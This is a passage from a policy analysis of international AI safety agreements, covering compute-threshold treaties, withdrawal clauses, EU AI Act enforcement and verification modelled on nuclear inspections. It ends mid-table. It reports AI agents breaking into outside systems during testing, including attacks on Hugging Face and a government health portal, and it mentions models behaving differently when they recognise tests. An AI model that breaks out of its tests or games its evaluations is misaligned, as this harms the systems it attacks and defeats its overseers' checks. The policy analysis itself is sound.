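In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, summarised in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). An international organisation would certify states that enforced agreed standards on their developers. To keep their certificates, those states would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues think this would give other countries a powerful incentive to sign if the United States and China adopted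 it. If neither did, the certified countries would mostly be cutting themselves off from the best models.

Trade restrictions would also be harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. A customs officer can test the gas in a refrigerator, but a developer can sell access to a model over the internet without shipping anything across a border. Advanced AI chips are more like CFCs, since they are physical goods that only a few firms can make. However, a Chinese negotiator would want a promise that joining the treaty would end the existing American restrictions on chip sales, and American officials might refuse to give one.

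### Duties that begin only when a model looks dangerous

Governments may also be reluctant to give up useful technology to prevent a danger that may never arrive. Drafters can make the most burdensome duties conditional. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" in which most developers would have few duties and nobody would have to stop without evidence about a particular model.

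National AI safety institutes would test any model whose training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeded a set amount. They would test it at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. Scholefield and colleagues say it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

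Scholefield and colleagues chose compute as the first trigger because inspectors can measure it, whereas a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the proposals they review set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the threshold and revise it.

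The treaty's computing threshold would need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. By one estimate, the computing required falls threefold each year. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years and could fall below an unchanged threshold. A fixed threshold also subjects the leading country to audits first, while its rivals can continue without them until they reach it. An American president might accept this if the audits were quick, but not if they regularly caused American companies to lose a lead of several months.

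The second trigger, a finding of unacceptable risk, depends on tests that are still immature. Britain's AI institute has said it cannot yet certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. He recommends designing tests that would persuade sceptical officials, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make such a weapon.

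The treaty's wording would determine what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and that states should ensure a pause if the institutes determine that it does. If the result were uncertain, a developer would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the second. Anthropic reported this kind of uncertainty about its models and biological weapons. Developers and cautious regulators would surely fight over which rule to use, and two governments that chose differently could each accuse the other of cheating.

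Close access to a model may require a security clearance, so each country's national institute would probably examine its own companies, and foreign governments would have to accept its results. China would then depend on an American agency's judgement of American models, and the United States on a Chinese agency's judgement of Chinese ones. A conditional duty to stop removes the fear of stopping for no reason, but a government must still trust its rival to recognise when the condition has been met.

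### The right to leave

States also fear being trapped in a treaty after circumstances change. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless all the parties agree or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances justifies leaving only in narrow conditions. Most arms control treaties therefore let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the departing state decides for itself whether they have.

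In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied how an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI might end. Finke's recommendation differs sharply from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that campaigns to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

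| Agreement | How a party can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months' notice, with reasons | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months' notice, with reasons | The United States left in June 2002 |
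| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Finke's proposal | Four months' notice, with reasons | Proposal only |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Twelve months' notice, with reasons, and loss of the state's large chip clusters | Proposal only |

The two proposals guard against different dangers. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest comparable project so far took about four months. If parties could withdraw with about four months' notice, they could resume development before the outsider overtook them. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

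Scher and colleagues are more worried about the departing state. Under their proposal, it would have to remove its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, during its year of notice. Other parties could then be fairly sure that it was not leaving to race. But a government that expects to lose its data centres if it changes its mind has a strong reason not to sign. A departing state could also keep the chips and accept the consequences, much as North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

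An end date is a milder form of exit. Finke recommends that the limits last for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions under which they could safely be relaxed. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A state that doubts the danger may accept five years of limits even if it would refuse an indefinite ban. But companies would spend the last of those years preparing to expand, and would lobby against an extension. If the limits could end only in the absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident.

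### The strict draft

Scher and colleagues assume that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that no treaty weaker than their draft would reliably prevent extinction. The draft prohibits training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The parties would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train, which would undermine the limits on computing.

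The draft treaty protects the countries that join first mainly through measures against other countries. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, while members could keep using existing AI under supervision. If any country, inside or outside the treaty, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The United States and China would each run their own checks on the other.

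The United States and China would both have to join at the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They expect nearly all other states to follow the United States and China, some of them under pressure. The two countries would also form the initial council that governs the agreement, and the council could amend the text by consensus of its members. Other countries would therefore have to accept rules that the United States and China could later change without their consent. India would find this hard to distinguish from the nuclear order it once called apartheid.

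The provision on force is legally weak. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that never joined it, and duties under the United Nations Charter override those under any other treaty. Scher and colleagues rely on the Charter's right of self-defence, but many governments deny that it allows an attack before a threat is imminent. Members might also disagree about whether a data centre was dangerous, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear power could cause a disaster.

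Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, the world would lose some benefits of AI, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. But they argue that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. They argue against waiting because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and more chips spread around the world with each year of delay. They also concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign. They therefore suggest starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, then moving to private disclosures about powerful systems, and setting binding limits only after the two countries have tested ways to verify compliance.

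### A framework convention that starts shallow

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thinks it is too late to call for a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake. He also suggested a new international institution to take on some functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union. He called for rigorous tests before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems, but Garekar reports no draft text or numerical limits. President Erdogan of Turkey asked for a common legal framework at the same session.

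A framework convention makes going first safer because a government can join early and decide later whether to accept each protocol. Any UN member, including China, could take part in Singapore's version from the start. The first stage could begin without the United States or China, but a protocol limiting frontier models would achieve little unless both accepted it.

Critics of framework conventions usually object that the binding protocols may come late or never. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992 and agreed the first binding limits at Kyoto in December 1997, but those limits did not take effect until 2005. If the computing needed for a given AI ability really falls threefold each year, it would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years, the time between the climate convention and Kyoto. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour a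 framework convention, recommend listing the future protocols in the original text with a timetable for negotiating them. They also recommend agreeing early on how to check compliance, and offering market access or a share of AI's benefits to states that join.

Because AI develops so quickly, Finke would reverse the order of the ozone convention by setting limits first and deciding later when to relax them. Many governments could not accept that order today, because they would bear the burden of the limits before they agreed on the danger. Scholefield and colleagues review work by other researchers who doubt that either kind of treaty is feasible soon. These researchers would rather strengthen the existing summits, standards bodies and safety institutes, which countries can join without ratifying anything.

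Starting with a shallow convention does not rule out the strict draft's limits later, since Scher and colleagues also begin with declarations and disclosures. The disagreement is largely about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. A slow convention could gather members and evidence first if those systems are decades away, but if they are a few years away, governments might still be negotiating the first protocol when they arrive.

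### Making safety the price of market access

Countries without leading AI companies could also act before Washington and Beijing agree. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that these countries jointly admit an AI company to their markets only if it submits its models to pre-release testing and independent audits. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. These countries could also share laboratories and an incident-reporting system, and LaForge and Orr want them to prepare common red lines for the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

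A country that regulates alone fears that companies will withhold their products and leave it behind. In 2024, Meta held back a new model from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. A large group of countries is harder to abandon. If testing and delay cost a developer $150 million, it would give up a market that earns it $100 million, but not a group of markets that earns it $2 billion. The countries that LaForge and Orr name produce more than a quarter of the world's economic output. Common standards would also let a company take one set of tests for all these countries. Because the rule would apply to every seller, no company would lose customers there to a less careful competitor. Ports apply the same principle when they inspect foreign ships under the Maritime Labour Convention.

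For this to work, the European Union and several large Asian economies would almost certainly have to take part and stay together under American pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A government that depends on American chips, cloud services or troops might leave the group in return for an exemption, and each departure would make the remaining market smaller and easier to abandon.

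Some critics doubt that middle powers should take this role. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* urges safety advocates there to turn from global governance to their own countries' interests. The forum post *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* summarises his January 2026 essay as warning that advocates who back rules at their own country's expense lose influence on other questions, such as how to cope with the harms of AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* calls a collective effort crucial but says that it "should remain modest", because no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole industry. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, arguing that the task of building safety frameworks falls to other countries because the two superpowers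 have chosen to compete.

LaForge and Orr hope that the group's example will encourage the two superpowers to adopt stronger safeguards. The group could directly control only what companies sell, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it in-house without seeking access to any foreign market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a test required before sale might have come too late to prevent the attack. Independent audits could also cover a company's internal work, but the company would have to let foreign auditors into its laboratories, and its own government might forbid that.

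## Can an AI safety rule be enforced before harm occurs?

Foreign auditors would have nothing to enforce unless the law made some conduct an offence even when it hurt nobody. Many laws do this. Police can fine a drunk driver who has hit nobody, because the offence is driving with too much alcohol in the blood. An AI rule can work the same way if it requires a company to do something specific in advance, such as test a model, report a model's escape or admit an inspector. Somebody must also be able to check whether the company complied, and the penalty must exceed what the company saves by not complying. The European Union's AI Act is intended to meet all these conditions for the most capable models.

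### The duties and the code

The Act covers providers of general-purpose models, the multi-task models that underlie chatbots and AI agents. Since 2 August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, inform firms that build products on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, and that models already on the market in August 2025 have longer to comply.

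These risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Council of Europe's convention names none of them.

A company can break most of these duties without harming anyone, and a regulator can check for a breach, such as a missing test report. The duty to reduce risks is harder to enforce because the Act does not specify how much reduction is enough. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk before putting it on the market.

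OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta is still bound by the Act's duties and must show in some other way that it complies. The code is similar in content to the Seoul commitments, but it lets a regulator ask signatories for proof.

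### Inspection, withdrawal and fines

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. In the meantime, it planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the panel's 60 members first met only shortly before the year ended.

The European Commission gained its full powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and, if they are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Article 92* allows it to request access to source code, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds model weights, the computers that host the model, and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators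 do, which is sensible because a provider that could see their questions might prepare its model for them.

If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request safeguards or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage, but the damage need not have occurred.

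The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information, so it does not need to prove that a model is dangerous before punishing a company that hides its tests.

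For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is 3 percent of turnover, which is €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

For any company above that size, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's turnover, or about 11 days of sales. If a company facing a maximum fine of €600 million thought it had a one in four chance of receiving the full amount, its expected cost would be €150 million, and it might well accept that to release an important model a month early. The fine also deters a fast-growing company less. If turnover has tripled since the previous year, the fine is at most 1 percent of the current figure.

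Withdrawal from the market can cost a company far more than a fine. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, a ban on its products there would take about two months to cost it as much as the maximum fine. The Commission's threat to remove a model is therefore more frightening than a fine, but it is also harder to use because European businesses would lose the model too.

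Companies also have legal protections that make a quick penalty unlikely. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards are reasonable because the law is new and its central terms are vague.

The Commission also needs people who understand the models. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. The Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to a report by Heise, a German technology site, cited in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Employees of AI companies can report violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel, which may reveal more than a questionnaire.

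### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026. It sent one set of questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but he thought they were less simple than the title suggested. Chinese companies also received requests. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 firms but did not name them (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*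 (2026)).

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Commission documents about their agents' break-ins during tests. Relying on a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on the incidents. The AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

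The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 4 December. That day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open them against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a finding that either company broke the Act, and had imposed no fine.

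The November questions show a weakness in any duty to report, since a company that doesn't search its records may find nothing to report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It had to ask how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Anthropic found its three break-ins only by going back through more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

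Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also exempts testing before release, except in real-world conditions. On this reading, a company has no duties under the Act while it is testing an unreleased model, even if the model attacks somebody.

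A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Act can apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, since it requires providers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of selling it. The exemption would also be a poor defence for any model already on sale when it was tested. But if the courts accept the lawyers' reading, Europe's main preventive law will not apply to unreleased models until they escape, and may not apply even after that.

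The Commission sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers, whereas the ILO first used Article 33 after eighty years. However, a formal case against two leading American companies would be a much harder test than these requests. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Virkkunen thinks fierce global competition could push companies to release products they have not tested enough (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). If she is right, companies most need the threat of a penalty when competition is fierce, which is also when their governments are most inclined to protect them from it.

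### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU also delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, days before the first of them were due to apply. High-risk systems are those used for decisions such as whom to hire, who gets a loan or who may enter a school, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect in late July 2026, moved the duties for the first group from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the second from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

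The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, chiefly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Many member states had also not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Firms could therefore have faced fines for failing to meet requirements that nobody had yet explained. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive.

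Civil rights groups answered that the delay would leave job applicants and benefit claimants exposed to faulty systems for longer, and called the wider package of changes a historic rollback of digital rights. The delay was also unfair to companies that had spent money to prepare on time, while their slower rivals could keep theirs. It may encourage companies to lobby against the next deadline instead of preparing for it. The missing standards were a real problem, but the EU could have postponed only the duties that depended on them.

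The same law added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. Because the victims were easy to identify, lawmakers tightened the rules on a harm the public had already seen while postponing rules on harms that are harder to trace to a particular system.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can find

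The Commission can threaten a company with the loss of its European customers. Neither the United States nor China has such authority over the other's laboratories. A treaty between them would depend on verification, in which others check whether a party does what it promised.

Under nuclear non-proliferation agreements, states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure it, compare buildings with their plans and keep sites under surveillance. This works well at declared sites. However, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the early system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, and that Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities.

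That failure persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites, and intelligence agencies can tell them where to look. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version of this system, or of the strongest systems for checking American and Russian missiles and nuclear tests. This record is encouraging but limited, because only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and it would not include undetected ones.

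The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI because its inspectors visit private factories. During some visits, the host may cover equipment or switch off computers that would reveal trade secrets, but it must find another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory at short notice. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because an accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a demand in return. If an AI treaty allowed inspections only after an accusation, governments might never request them either.

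Inspectors can also succeed without changing a government's behaviour. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. The other members eventually suspended some of its rights. The IAEA cannot punish anyone and reports to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. If an AI treaty used the same route, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could block any penalty against themselves.

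Verification can break down for reasons unrelated to cheating, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left it in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran then began to exceed its limits. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended the treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect its numerical limits, but they could no longer send inspectors to check.

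### What rivals could check about AI

Governments could check compliance with an AI treaty by counting chips, monitoring data centres, examining training runs or comparing test results. They already have some means of doing the first two, but very few for the last two.

| What a treaty might check | Checks that exist | Checks that are only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Makers' sales records and national export licences | An international register, with inspectors who match chips to it |
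| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits and electricity use | Routine visits by inspectors from a rival country |
| Training runs | Developers' own records and reports | Chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of what they train |
| Test results | Tests by national institutes and private auditors; EU evaluations on demand, a power the Commission has not reported using | Joint tests by rival states |

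Satellites can find the largest data centres but not every dangerous one. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy 100,000 chips for about a month and draw some 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, which would be hard to hide. But a month-long run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' strict draft, would need only 1,000 chips and about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. To enforce that limit, governments would have to trace the chips themselves, including those already sold.

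Inspectors who know where the chips are could then check how their owners use them. Baker draws on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer keeps a full record of its training runs, and inspectors check that the fingerprints on a random sample of chips match it. If a developer secretly used 2 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of only 150 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. However, the sample would not include chips in a building that the developer had not declared, which is the gap that Iraq exploited.

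Baker concludes that the main difficulties of this approach are no worse than those states overcame for nuclear weapons, provided engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. He also recommends starting with a limited system, as the United States and the Soviet Union did by inspecting each other's medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

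His optimism has limits, some of which he acknowledges. It covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it assumes that developers cannot use ordinary chips instead. Governments may also accept less intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, as long as they consider AI a smaller threat. And unlike uranium, a finished model can be copied onto a few disks by a thief or a disloyal employee, so inspectors could count every chip in a country and still not know who has the models trained on them.

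Test results would be the hardest to verify, even though they are the best evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A government would have to be sure that its rival had tested the version of the model it later used, and that the model had not behaved better because it recognised the test. The Commission addresses this by demanding the same level of access as an employee and switching off the logs. The American and Chinese governments are each unlikely to give the other's officials that kind of access to their own companies' best models.

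Even without penalties, inspections could make restraint less risky by warning the honest side that its rival is cheating. In the example of two rivals with an expected loss from disaster of 2, if the honest side learned of cheating early enough to resume its own work and secure 0.9 instead of 0, it would need only about 9 percent confidence in its rival's restraint, rather than 50 percent, to justify its own. The warning has to come quickly, however. If an agency takes three months to confirm a forbidden training run that lasted one month, the honest side learns of it too late to respond in this way.

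## Do incidents bring the binding rules that foresight did not?

After a disaster, governments have often agreed to rules they had previously refused. International rules on lifeboats, oil tankers and nuclear accidents all followed events that shocked the public in several countries. But some of those rules took more than a decade to come into force, and many disasters led to no treaty.

### From the Titanic to Covid-19

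| Disaster | Treaty | Months from event to adoption | Months from event to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1914) | 21 | Never in force; a successor took effect in 1933 |
| *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, March 1967 | MARPOL, on pollution from ships (1973, revised 1978) | 79 | 198 |
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | ILO convention on major industrial accidents (1993) | 102 | 145 |
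| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | Conventions on early notification and on assistance (1986) | 5 | 6 and 10 |
| Covid-19, from January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement (2025) | 63 | Not in force |

The count for Covid-19 starts on 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency.

The *Titanic* had lifeboat places for about 1,180 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and some 1,500 died. Its owners had obeyed the law. British lifeboat rules dated from 1894 and set the same requirement for all ships above 10,000 tons, while the *Titanic* measured more than 46,000. Thirteen governments met in London in November 1913 and signed a convention the following January. It required lifeboat places for everyone, a constant radio watch on large passenger ships and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but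 the First World War prevented this. Some countries applied parts of it anyway, and governments agreed on a replacement in 1929.

The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Governments first adopted two treaties in November 1969, covering who should pay for such spills and when a coastal state may act against a foreign ship. MARPOL followed in 1973, but to take effect it needed ratification by 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, with less than 1 percent of world tonnage between them. Many governments were holding back because they found its annex on chemical cargoes technically difficult to apply.

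A series of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77, several in or near American waters, led governments to resume negotiations. In February 1978 they absorbed MARPOL into a protocol that gave its parties three extra years to apply the rules on chemicals. A month later the *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany with about 220,000 tonnes of oil. The combined treaty took effect in October 1983. The new spills created pressure to act, but postponing the chemical rules, which were the most difficult to meet, probably did as much to win ratifications.

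The ILO's convention on industrial accidents, adopted after the far deadlier leak at Bhopal, has attracted far fewer states. It requires employers to identify dangerous installations, assess the hazards and prepare for emergencies. Two ratifications were enough to bring it into force, but only about 20 countries have joined, and India did not ratify it until 2008. Several governments with large chemical industries had already acted on their own. The European Community had passed a directive in 1982, after an accident at Seveso in Italy, and in 1986 the US Congress required companies to tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they held. Governments that already had such laws had less reason to spend parliamentary time on a convention.

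WHO members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025, after Covid-19 had killed at least seven million people by official counts. The United States had left the talks in January 2025. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses, and negotiators left the details to an annex. States cannot sign the treaty until they have adopted the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

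A second set of pandemic rules moved faster because it amended the existing International Health Regulations, which bind every member that does not object within a set time. WHO members adopted the amendments in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. British delegates proposed a similar procedure for the ILO in 1919, but others thought it too intrusive.

Disasters do not reliably shorten ratification. MARPOL took 119 months from adoption to entry into force, and the ILO convention took 42. The Seabed Treaty, which no disaster preceded, took 17. It also required very little of anyone, so the comparison mostly suggests that governments still consider how burdensome a rule is, even after its absence has harmed people.

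The table has the same bias as a list of preventive treaties, because it leaves out the disasters that led to no treaty. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest accidental oil spill at sea, yet there is still no global treaty on offshore drilling safety. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed stricter treaty rules on reactor design. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

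### Why the Chernobyl treaties took five months

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. By 26 September, governments had adopted two treaties, one requiring states to notify others of such an accident and one on helping the affected country.

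In the summer of 1986, government experts drafted two treaties on nuclear accidents in about four weeks. They could work so quickly because much of the text already existed in non-binding IAEA guidelines. The IAEA had experts draw these up after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, without killing anyone. It published the guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and those on reporting accidents in 1985.

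Both treaties also required little of states, and three states were enough to bring either into force. A state that promises to report accidents does not have to change its reactors. Governments left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. They did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies on national reports that other governments review.

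John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that laws change when a problem commands attention, somebody has already worked out a solution, and the political mood is favourable. These conditions rarely last, because the public moves on. An official who starts drafting after a disaster may finish after ministers have lost interest, so supporters of a rule gain a great deal from having a text ready.

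Before the *Titanic* sank, governments had already scheduled a conference on radio for June 1912. The delegates took about a month to finish a treaty with new rules on communication between ships, and it took effect in July 1913. No conference had been planned on lifeboats, and the lifeboat rules were not even signed until 21 months after the sinking.

Incidents can also bring binding agreements between companies. In 2012 labour groups drafted a contract on fire and building safety in Bangladesh's clothing factories, to take effect once four large brands had signed, but only two did. A factory fire that November killed more than 110 people, but no others joined. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed, killing more than 1,100. Within about three weeks, dozens of brands had signed an expanded version of the contract that let unions take a company to binding arbitration. In 2018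 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case. Some large American retailers preferred a weaker scheme of their own, but the contract shows that companies can make promises to each other and to unions that a court will enforce.

### What companies and governments did after July 2026

The AI incidents disclosed from July 2026 resemble Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl because they were alarming but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each revealed that its AI had broken into outside systems during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

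| Date in 2026 | Response | Who took part | Legally binding? | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From August | Pauses in training and testing | OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Most other developers |
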